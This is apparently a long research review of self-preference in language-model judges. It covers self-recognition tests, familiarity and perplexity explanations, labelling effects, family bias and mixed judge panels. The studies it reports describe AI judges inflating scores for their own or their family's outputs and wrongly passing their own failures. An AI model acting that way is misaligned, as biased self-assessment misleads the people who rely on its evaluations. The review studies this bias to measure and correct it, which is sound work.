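The better a model recognised its own text, the more it preferred it. The effect carried over to new material. A GPT-3.5 model trained to recognise its own XSum summaries scored 0.738 for recognition and 0.750 for preference on CNN articles. Models trained on unrelated tasks fell on the same straight line as the others, which Panickssery and colleagues take as a sign that fine-tuning itself did not distort the relationship.

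They also checked whether the training had improved the models' summaries, which would justify a stronger preference. It had not. Judges gave the fine-tuned models' summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the original models' summaries, slightly below an even split.

### What the fine-tuning leaves open

The control tasks suggest a simpler explanation. Training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary taught it nothing about authorship, yet when it was then asked which summary it had written, it scored 0.169, rejecting its own about 83% of the time. A model that had only lost the ability to recognise its own text would score about 0.5. GPT-3.5 probably kept picking the longer summary regardless of the question.

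The same could have happened with recognition training. The recognition and preference prompts share their instructions, layout and answer format, and differ mainly in a sentence or two about what to choose. A model that has learned from 500 examples to choose its own summary may keep choosing it when asked which summary it prefers. For the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, the recognition and preference scores differ by at most 0.10 in all 32 pairs, as we would expect if the model no longer distinguished the two questions.

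The experiment shows that training a model to pick out its own text can make it choose that text in a preference test, but not that recognition causes the preference in models without this training. A stricter test would teach recognition in one format and measure preference in a very different one, such as scoring texts one at a time.

The results for Llama 2 are also hard to interpret. The paper's introduction reports accuracy above 90% after training on 500 examples, but the model's average confidence in its own summaries was only 0.454 on XSum and 0.592 on CNN when it was trained and tested on the same dataset.

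Panickssery and colleagues also found a link between models' answers about authorship and preference on individual summaries. Before any fine-tuning, the more confident GPT-3.5 was that it had written an XSum summary, the more it tended to prefer that summary, with a rank correlation of 0.41. But the correlation was 0.73 for Llama 2, which could barely recognise its own summaries. The two answers can therefore agree closely without any recognition, for instance if a model labels whichever summary it prefers as its own.

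The researchers call their evidence for causation "initial" and suggest rewording a model's text to make it harder to recognise, then seeing whether the preference falls. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tried this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Replacing some words with synonyms reduced both recognition and preference, as expected if recognition causes the preference. They then had the judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's style. Both recognition and preference rose, even though the shared style should have made recognition harder still.

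Mahbub and Feng conclude that when a judge can't tell the answers apart by style, it chooses the one whose content it agrees with. If so, asking a model which answer it wrote partly measures which answer it agrees with, and a correlation between recognition and preference is hard to avoid.

### Later tests on more models

In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) tested ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Each model wrote questions, modelled on security questions, whose answers should help it tell itself from other models. All ten models answered them without knowing their purpose, and each model then tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that revealed a model's name or developer.

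Some models exceeded 90% accuracy on particular questions, but none recognised itself consistently. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time, so both usually picked Opus's answer. Weaker and stronger models alike generally claimed the stronger model's answer as their own. The researchers found much the same pattern when they asked which answer the models preferred, so they suggest that models look for the best answer whichever question they receive.

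Much of the remaining success came from habits that are easy to spot. Llama 3 70B often opened by complimenting the user, and Claude 3 Opus often began with a mild refusal before answering anyway. In the published results for answers of up to 100 words, accuracy averaged 57% for answers with an opening remark, and 50.5% across the ten models for answers with neither an opening remark nor a refusal. Without either, accuracy ranged from 37% for Command R+ to 67% for Llama 3 70B.

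Averaging over all the models cancels out differences in how good their answers are, as it does on the diagonal of a judge-by-author matrix, so guessing would give 50%. As a group, these models therefore showed almost no ability to recognise their own answers when there were no obvious giveaways, though Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus may have had some.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, repeated the exercise with newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Ten models each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, covering stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then did two tasks on all the texts, one text at a time. The first was to label the text as its own or not, and the second was to pick the author from a list of the ten models.

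In the first task, average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Since each model wrote only a tenth of the texts, always answering "no" would have scored 90%. In the second task, accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Telling the models in advance that one of the ten had written the text hardly helped.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model labels 60% of its own texts and 30% of other models' texts as its own. It can clearly recognise its own text to some extent, but its accuracy would be only 69%, because the other models' texts outnumber its own by nine to one. The right comparison is between the rates at which a model labels its own texts and other texts as its own. The second task is more convincing, but a model that names the same author almost every time will score about 10%, however well it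 could recognise its own text in a direct comparison.

Other experiments also give conflicting results. Panickssery and colleagues mention a 2023 test on short fables in which GPT-3.5 recognised its own text better than GPT-4, which scored below 50%. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Laine and colleagues in which some models scored clearly above chance and others did not. *AwarenessBench*, a test published in September 2026, builds on that work. In one task, a model reads a text it wrote and a text by another author, and has to identify which of the two authors it is. In a second task, it has to match new texts to the same two authors. Separating the tasks is useful because a model might be able to sort texts by author without being able to identify which author it is.

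### Whose text do models claim?

When the models tested by Bai and colleagues named an author, they nearly always chose a GPT or Claude model. Those two families received 94.0% of the guesses for the short texts and 97.7% for the long ones, but had written only 40% of the texts. Only five of the ten models ever named themselves as the author of a short text, and only four did for a long one.

The written reasoning of four of the models helps explain this. They often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as top-tier and attributed good writing to them. GPT-5 mistook a phrase in a text by Gemini for a habit of Claude's, and in one case dismissed "gpt-5" as the name of a model that did not exist yet. GLM-4.5 identified nearly half of all texts as its own, and when asked who it was, it answered "Claude" half the time.

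These mistakes affect what a preference based on recognition would look like. If a model favours whatever it takes to be its own, and it takes many models' texts to be its own, the extra support will go to all of them. The single-text test by Panickssery and colleagues shows how this could happen. The table gives each model's average confidence that it had written a summary:

| Model asked | Llama 2's summaries | GPT-3.5's summaries | GPT-4's summaries | People's summaries |
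|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.715 | 0.726 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.860 | 0.878 | 0.885 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4 | 0.195 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.013 |

GPT-3.5 was about equally likely to claim summaries by any of the three models as its own, and less likely to claim people's. If attributing a text to itself made GPT-3.5 favour that text, it would prefer model-written text in general, with hardly any extra preference for its own. GPT-4 denied writing almost all the summaries, including its own, and was most likely to claim Llama 2's. The average is 0.547 across the three cells where a model judged its own summaries and 0.569 across the six where it judged another model's. As a group, the models showed no sign of recognising their own summaries when they had no second text for comparison.

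### A familiar voice

Some models can still tell their own text from people's very reliably. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could do so in direct comparisons, even after they controlled for length. (This is Nina Panickssery, not the lead author of the news-summary study.) The base model, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, could do it barely or not at all.

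In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was shown one-sentence news summaries and asked whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries, and near zero for summaries by people. But it gave similarly high probabilities for summaries by its base model, which had not been trained as an assistant.

G. then had Llama write summaries in character, for example as a librarian or a pirate. When Llama returned to its usual role, it labelled the librarian's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.89, but the pirate's with a probability of only 0.05. Llama therefore seems to recognise a voice close to its usual one, rather than recognising that it wrote the text. It might also label an unrelated model's text as its own if the voice were similar, but a test that only compares its summaries with people's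 can't show how often that would happen.

A model's own text can affect it even when nobody asks about authorship. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read answers by all five and measured how uncertain each model's next-word predictions were. Every model's predictions were least uncertain on its own answers. If each model were equally likely to have its lowest uncertainty on any of the five models' answers, this result would occur by chance about once in 3,000 experiments. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest in those with about 70 billion.

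This is recognition only in a loose sense, and it is closely related to familiarity. G. and Lindsey also found that Llama 3.1 70B could report when someone else had written the opening of its answer, but it used a different internal process. A model might therefore fail the tests by Davidson and Bai and still respond differently to its own text. All five models in the matrix are well behind current systems.

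A more recent study, *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), examined 25 open-weight models from 14 developers. In 13 of them, the internal representations distinguished the model's own message from others. The paper treats this internal distinction as a lower level than recognition, so the result doesn't establish that those models can identify their own text when they act as judges.

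### Being told who wrote a text

Labels can shift a judge's choices even if it does not recognise its own text. Panickssery and colleagues labelled each summary with its author's name, then swapped the names. GPT-4's preference for its own XSum summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it favoured whichever summaries carried its name. GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.61 to 0.46.

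On the CNN articles, swapping the author labels only lowered GPT-4's preference for its own summaries from 0.94 to 0.89. Something in the summaries mattered far more than the stated author, which is evidence against a belief about authorship driving the preference on those articles. The swap did not affect Llama 2's preference on either collection.

Since those labels were real model names, GPT-4 may have been responding to its reputation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoids this problem by using only "your own selection" and "another language model" as labels. The ten judges, including GPT-5.5, scored sets of story ingredients that they and the other models had picked from a fixed list. Each judge saw its own sets and equally good sets by others, with both true and false labels.

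The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label, while the actual source of the selection changed them by only 0.02. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. On average, compared with their unlabelled scores, about two-thirds of the gap came from judges marking down work labelled as another model's, and the rest from marking up work labelled as their own. The effect was smaller for written research proposals, where the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten compared with the "other" label but lowered feasibility scores.

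Chae and colleagues see this as broadly consistent with the recognition account, because a judge that worked out who wrote a text might react as it does to a label. That would still require the judge to work it out. Let *h* be the share of its own work that a judge recognises, and *f* the share of other models' work that it wrongly claims. If recognising a text has the same effect as reading the label, then:

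premium from recognition = 0.43 × (h − f)

A judge that labels 60% of its own texts (*h*) and 40% of other models' texts (*f*) as its own would add less than 0.09 points to its own scores. A judge that labels every text as its own would add nothing, because *h* and *f* would be equal.

Without labels, by comparison, the average premium was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06, after the researchers left out two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Under the same assumption, the upper end of that interval corresponds to a gap of about 14 percentage points between *h* and *f*. The selections did contain clues to their authors. A simple classifier identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. If the judges used these clues, the effect on the average premium was small, although the premium varied considerably between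 judges.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* changed which model the judge was told it was, rather than the label on the text. GPT-4o was asked to pair names with positive and negative words. Through OpenAI's API, with no instruction saying which model it was, it showed no preference between its own name and its rivals'. It favoured ChatGPT's name in more than 90% of pairings when told that it was ChatGPT, and a rival's name in more than 99% when told that it was that rival.

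The same study found smaller shifts in more practical judgements. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it gave a job candidate who praised GPT a score of 5.17 out of 7 and one who praised Gemini 4.98. When it was told that it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. Each prompt contained both the identity and the names, so the model had nothing to recognise. These results show that beliefs about identity can bias a judge, but not that unlabelled text produces such beliefs.

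### What a flat diagonal rules out

If models prefer their own text because they recognise it, each should favour its own text more than other models' text. Laurito and colleagues' matrices show no clear rise along the diagonal, where each model judges its own text, so it is unlikely that all five models both reliably recognised their own descriptions, abstracts and film summaries and strongly favoured what they recognised.

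The models might still favour text they recognise as their own, but have failed to recognise it in these tasks. GPT-4 could often pick out its own news summaries, but nobody asked it whether it had written the product descriptions. The diagonal could also be flat because the judges mistook other models' text for their own. If every judge took all the model-written texts for its own and the human ones for somebody else's, it would favour all the models equally, and the matrix would show only a general preference for model-written text.

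In the newer medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, the judges seem to have favoured answers from other models in their family almost as much as their own. Self-recognition could explain this only if the judges mistook those models' answers for their own nearly as often as they recognised their own.

Researchers could test these possibilities with a second matrix for the same texts, showing how often each judge claims to have written each author's work. If recognition causes the preference, judges should favour an author's texts more when they claim them more often, even if the claims are wrong. Researchers would have to collect the claims and the preferences in separate sessions so that one answer did not influence the other. A judge might still claim a text because it rates it highly, so they would also need to vary how recognisable the text is while keeping its content and quality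 the same.

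## Do judges favour text they find easy to predict?

In 2024, Wataoka and colleagues proposed the familiarity explanation, which is that judges favour text they can easily predict. They had found that GPT-4 preferred its own answers even when people preferred the other model's, and they suspected that low perplexity was the reason. They couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they tested the idea on other judges.

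### How biased was GPT-4?

The answers came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Eight models from 2023 judged pairs from this collection, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model. The bias score is the difference between two rates of agreement with people:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, given that people did) − P(judge picks the other answer, given that people did)

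People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, a rate of 0.945. They preferred the other model's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 of those, a rate of about 0.425. GPT-4's bias score is the difference between these rates, 0.520, which is the highest of the eight models. Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B also had clearly positive scores. The other five models' scores were close to zero, and three of them were negative.

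A judge that agrees with people equally often in both situations scores 0, even if it makes many mistakes. But the score treats every human vote as correct, so even a perfect judge can look biased when one model nearly always wins. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 95 of 100 pairs, and people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. On average, they would vote against GPT-4 in 14 pairs, but its answer would be better in 9.5 of those. A perfect judge would agree with people in only 32% of those 14 pairs and in 99% of the other 86, so its bias score would be 0.67.

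In the real data, people voted for GPT-4 in 88% of the pairs, close to the 86% in this example. Voting errors could therefore account for much of the 0.520 score. The score also doesn't compare GPT-4 with other judges, so it doesn't show whether they would have chosen GPT-4's answers in the same 278 pairs.

One of those pairs answered a request to list blue items. GPT-4 explained that it couldn't see physical objects before giving its list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced models may reward answers that follow policies the models have learned, such as stating a premise before answering. A preference for that way of answering needn't depend on how predictable the wording is.

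### Does the more predictable answer win?

To test the role of perplexity, Wataoka and colleagues measured how hard each answer was for each judge to predict, given the question. They sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, and compared how often judges and people chose the first answer at each level of difference. They could do this for six of the eight judges, but not for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

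Four of the six models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did: both Vicuna models, Koala 13B and a 12-billion-parameter model from the Open Assistant project. StableLM showed no clear tendency, and the paper's text and captions give conflicting results for Dolly.

The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For the same four judges, an answer with a given advantage in predictability won about as often whether or not the judge had written it. All six judges' own answers were also more predictable to them, on average, than other models' answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference exists because models prefer familiar text.

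The bias scores don't fit this conclusion well. If predictability produces self-preference, all four judges should show it, but only Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B had a substantial positive score. Vicuna 7B's was close to zero, and the Open Assistant model's was negative. These small models may have judged too erratically for a bias to show, although the effect of perplexity was still visible.

In a later check, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, including Llama 3.1, also responded to differences in perplexity more than people did. But they judged only answers by other models, so the check doesn't show how they treat their own text.

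*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found a weaker relationship when judges compared answers in different languages. The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one, so something about the language itself also affected the choice.

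### Can predictability explain the family premium?

Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict their own family's text more easily (perplexity of about 2) than other text (about 4). To see how closely this difference tracks the family premium, they added to their regression a measure of how much more predictable each judge found one answer in a pair than the other. The family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, which means that being from the same family raised the odds of a judge's support by about 12% instead of 35%. If a judge would otherwise split its choices evenly, the family advantage falls from about 7 percentage points to 3.

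The 61% fall in the coefficient doesn't mean that predictability causes 61% of the premium. Suppose the developers of Gemma trained all their models on answers full of bulleted lists, and also trained them to rate such answers highly. A Gemma judge would find another Gemma model's lists easy to predict and would also score them well. Adding predictability to the regression would then reduce the family coefficient, even if predictability had no effect on the judge's choices.

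The percentage is uncertain for statistical reasons too. Coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a researcher adds a predictor, even one unrelated to family. Awuni and colleagues also measured predictability only over the first 400 characters of each answer. If the predictability of the opening doesn't closely match that of the whole answer, the regression may understate the role of familiarity. An answer may also be predictable because it is clear and correct, which would give the judge a good reason to prefer it.

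The remaining family coefficient is statistically significant (p = 0.006). It could come from something other than familiarity, or from familiarity that the 400 characters didn't capture. Awuni and colleagues think a better test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

### Testing familiarity and recognition on the same judges

Pombal and colleagues tested both explanations on nine open-weight judges, including Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss-120B. Most of these models are from 2025 and are newer than the judges in the other perplexity studies. The researchers used the own-model ratio from their main experiment. This ratio is how often a judge wrongly passes its own failures divided by how often it wrongly passes unrelated models' failures.

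For the familiarity test, they divided all the texts into four groups by how surprising each judge found them, and recalculated the ratio within each group. If familiarity explained the whole preference, the ratio should be close to 1 when the judge finds its own and other text equally predictable. For the recognition test, they asked each judge whether it had written each text, and calculated separate ratios for the texts it correctly claimed and those it failed to claim:

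| Benchmark | Most predictable quarter of texts | Own text the judge claimed | Own text the judge did not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

In the most predictable quarter, judges still favoured their own text on LiveCodeBench (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61) and very slightly on HealthBench (1.01 to 1.06), but not on IFEval (0.89 to 1.03). The other three quarters contain too little of the judges' own text to give reliable ratios.

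Pombal and colleagues take this as evidence against familiarity, but the groups are too broad to match texts closely on predictability. The texts came from 12 models, so a judge's own texts make up about a twelfth of them, while each group contains a quarter. All of a judge's own texts could therefore sit at the most predictable end of the first group. The judge would then still find its own text easier to predict than the text it was compared with, and familiarity could produce a ratio above 1.

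A judge may claim to have written code because it looks good, as the models tested by Davidson and colleagues often seemed to do. This could weaken the evidence from the recognition results, which otherwise look more decisive, especially on LiveCodeBench, where judges were lenient towards code they claimed and strict towards the rest. Suppose a quarter of every model's faulty code looks plausible, and a judge passes 40% of the plausible code and 15% of the rest, whoever wrote it. Suppose also that the judge claims its own code only when that code looks plausible.

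This judge passes 21.25% of each model's faulty code, including its own, so it has no self-preference. But if we split its own code by whether it claimed to have written it, the ratios are 0.40/0.2125 = 1.88 and 0.15/0.2125 = 0.71, almost exactly the published figures. The split could therefore produce this pattern even if recognition had no effect on the judge's verdicts.

Familiarity could also explain the link, since a judge that finds a piece of code easy to predict may be more likely both to claim it and to pass it. A fairer comparison would match code for predictability and include other models' code that the judge wrongly claimed. If false claims raised the pass rate as much as correct ones, actual authorship would not explain the increase. If claimed and unclaimed code passed equally often once matched for predictability, recognition would be a weaker explanation than familiarity.

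Length also made a large difference on LiveCodeBench. Across all 12 judges, the own-model ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest. Pombal and colleagues think longer outputs are harder to assess, which would leave more room for bias.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* offers two other arguments against the idea that judges favour familiar text. Predictability can't explain why labels shifted the judges' scores for identical content, although it could still matter when there are no labels. Familiarity should also have made judges favour their own selections of story ingredients, since each judge selected in a distinctive way, but the study found no clear preference for them. This is only modest evidence, because a list chosen from a fixed menu contains little wording that could be familiar.

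### Rewriting both answers in one style

If a judge favours its own text because of the wording, giving both answers the same style should weaken the preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this using their DBG score, which compares a judge's verdicts on its own answers with those of independent judges. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in each pair in the same style, either attractive or humorous. The researchers excluded DeepSeek-V3 from the independent judges so that it wouldn't assess its own prose.

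The paper gives these examples, in percentage points:

| Judge | New style | DBG score before | DBG score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, chat model | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat model | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |

Rewriting reduced the score by 30% to 61%. Chen, Wang and colleagues infer that style contributes to the preference and that content may explain some of the rest.

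Guessing could also explain the weaker judges' results, because a judge that guesses gets a high DBG score if its own answers rarely deserve to win. Llama 3.1 8B would score 18.7 by guessing if its answers deserved to win about 31% of the time. If DeepSeek-V3's rewriting improved the weaker answers enough to raise that share to 43%, guessing would give a score of about 7. The fall in score could then come from better answers rather than a less familiar style.

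The researchers checked whether the rewriting had changed the content by converting one model's answers into numerical representations of their meaning. The representations from before and after the rewriting largely overlapped. But two answers with the same meaning can differ in clarity, so the rewriting may still have improved the answers' quality.

Even if style causes the fall, the experiment can't distinguish familiarity from recognition, because rewriting both makes a judge's own text harder to recognise and removes wording the judge finds easy to predict.

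A related experiment changed the judges instead of the answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same collection of conversations, UltraChat-200k. The trained models had DBG scores of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the chat versions released by their developers. (The paper also gives starting scores of 10.5 and 2.1, apparently for the base models.) The familiarity explanation predicts lower scores, because identical training should make each model's text more familiar to the other. Identical training should also make the two models' texts harder to tell apart and give the models more similar standards for a good answer, and either effect could lower the scores too.

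### Judges that make the same mistakes

A judge may also find an answer familiar because it would have given the same answer itself, however it worded it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of likeness by comparing models' answers to multiple-choice questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

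Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each answer 60% of five-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 36% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 4%, making 40%. If they actually agree on 70%, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.5. The published measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to every option, so it also reflects their confidence.

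Nine judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families then marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without seeing an answer key. The questions were 8,707 hard problems from MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects.

Judges marked more answers as correct when the model that wrote them was more similar to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since more accurate models should get higher marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for three of the smaller judges, Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%.

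Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to favour candidates like themselves. But it may reflect shared errors more than a preference. If a judge worked out its own answer to each question and marked another model's answer as correct whenever the two matched, that model's score would be how often they agree, which is one of the numbers in the similarity formula. Two models with the same misconceptions would then give each other high marks, regardless of how predictable their prose was.

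The result is therefore better evidence of shared mistakes, which may explain some family premiums, than of a preference for familiar wording. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which suggests that family boundaries may matter less over time.

### How alike are texts from different families?

If models from different developers write similarly, a judge could find all their text familiar and might therefore prefer model-written text in general. The most prominent evidence of this similarity comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per request from each of 25 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen models.

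The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the lists were. Average similarity between the responses of two different models ranged from 71% to 82% across pairs. DeepSeek-V3's responses were almost as close to GPT-4o's (81%) as to a Qwen model's (82%).

Some responses also shared exact phrases. When asked for a short description of a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used "Elevate your iPhone with our". Laurito and colleagues' judges chose between texts of this kind, so shared sales language could be part of what they preferred.

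The similarity figures are hard to interpret without a comparison. Randomly paired responses to different requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this only gives a sense of the scale. Any two descriptions of iPhone cases will be more alike than a description of a case and a metaphor about time.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison, using pairs of responses to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of Jiang and colleagues' range. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, which they treat as the original study's main threshold for convergence. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

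Models can also favour the same few ideas. In 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% compared time to a river. In the original researchers' data from 43 open-weight models, the share was 90.2%. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Neither study collected metaphors from people, who might also mention rivers often, so we can't tell from these figures whether models resemble one another more than human writers do.

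### Alike, but easy to tell apart

Despite these similarities, a program can accurately identify which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on labelled texts by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. On new texts, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the difference between the models' texts lay in how often each model used particular words. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) describes these patterns as fingerprints that persist across model families and types of prompt.

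Both findings can be true because a classifier can combine many small differences that barely affect a text's meaning. Suppose A-Large and B-Large write nearly the same lamp description but differ in minor habits, such as a favourite adjective or a way of ending a sentence. Each of A-Large's habits appears in 60% of its own descriptions and 40% of B-Large's. A classifier using one habit would identify the author correctly 60% of the time. Going with the majority of 25 independent habits would raise that to about 85%, and using 75 would raise it to about 96%. The two models' descriptions would still score as very similar on a measure of overall meaning.

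Familiarity could therefore produce all three preferences at once. Phrases that most models use would help any model's text, and habits specific to the judge or its family would further help text that shares them.

But Awuni and colleagues compared only model-written answers. To test whether familiarity explains the general preference for model-written text, researchers also need to know how predictable the same judge finds human text. Three of the five judges in Laurito and colleagues' experiments (Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 72B) are open-weight models, so researchers could calculate how predictable each finds the human and model-written versions of the same item. If the human versions were just as predictable, familiarity would be a poor explanation for these judges' general preference.

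Sun and colleagues found that a classifier could still identify authors after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised their texts. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the texts in the experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, it may therefore have left some of each author's habits in place. The judges could have been responding to those habits as well as to the content.

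## Do mixed panels and other remedies remove the preference?

A common remedy for a biased judge is a panel of judges from several model families. Ansari and colleagues recommend such panels for medical benchmarks. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* relies on a majority vote of Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges to reduce their preferences for their own families, which range from −2.8 to +3.8 points. A panel can reduce preferences that differ from judge to judge, but not a preference that all the judges share.

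Suppose three judges from families A, B and C score lamp descriptions that shoppers would find equally good. Each judge adds 2 points to any model-written description and 1 more if a model from its own family wrote it. Family D has no judge on the panel:

| Judge | A's text | B's text | C's text | D's text | Person's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
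| C | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Average | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 | 7 | 5 |

The panel treats A, B and C alike, but each still gets a third of the family premium because it has a judge on the panel. D, which has no judge there, scores 0.33 points lower than they do, and the person scores 2.33 points lower. Adding judges from more families would shrink the 0.33-point gap, but the person would still be 2 points behind D.

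A majority vote can strengthen a preference that the judges share. If three judges each choose a model's text over a person's in 80% of pairs, independently of one another, the majority chooses it in about 90%. With nine such judges, the figure is 98%. If the judges always made the same choices, it would stay at 80%. Independence between judges usually improves a panel, but here it would make the panel choose the person's text less often.

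### How much does the make-up of a panel matter?

Awuni and colleagues compared panels of judges drawn from their four families of 2024 models. Their reference panel had one judge from each family. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates gave a different result from the reference panel in 18.5% of pairwise comparisons (95% interval 16.4% to 20.8%).

Favouritism probably explains only part of this. Judges also differ in their standards and in how much the order of the answers affects their choices, so almost any change to the panel changes some results. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of results, depending on the family. Using a single Qwen judge instead of the panel changed 22.1%, and using a single Gemma judge changed 58.3%, largely because the Gemma judge often chose the first answer.

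The balanced panel isn't neutral either. It keeps about a quarter of each family's premium, which is 2.1 points for Gemma and 0.9 for Llama, so a Gemma answer still has a slight advantage over a Llama answer. Awuni and colleagues advise evaluators not to let one candidate's family dominate a panel, and to report how the results change when the panel changes. This is sensible advice for ranking models, but their experiment included no human text, so it can't show how a balanced panel affects a general preference for model text.

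### When judges agree with each other but not with people

Judges from different families often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

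effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18 independent votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member, Qwen3 32B, was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, the best judge was not always the same, and an evaluator needs the correct answers to identify it.

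Even this low count could overstate how well a panel protects against a general preference for model-written text. The correlation measures whether judges err on the same items, so it doesn't detect a preference that affects every item equally. Nine judges could count as nine effective votes and still all prefer model-written text.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared agreement among judges with agreement among people. In one of their two benchmarks, three people and five judges rated 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The judges were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. These are the average correlations between two raters:

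| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

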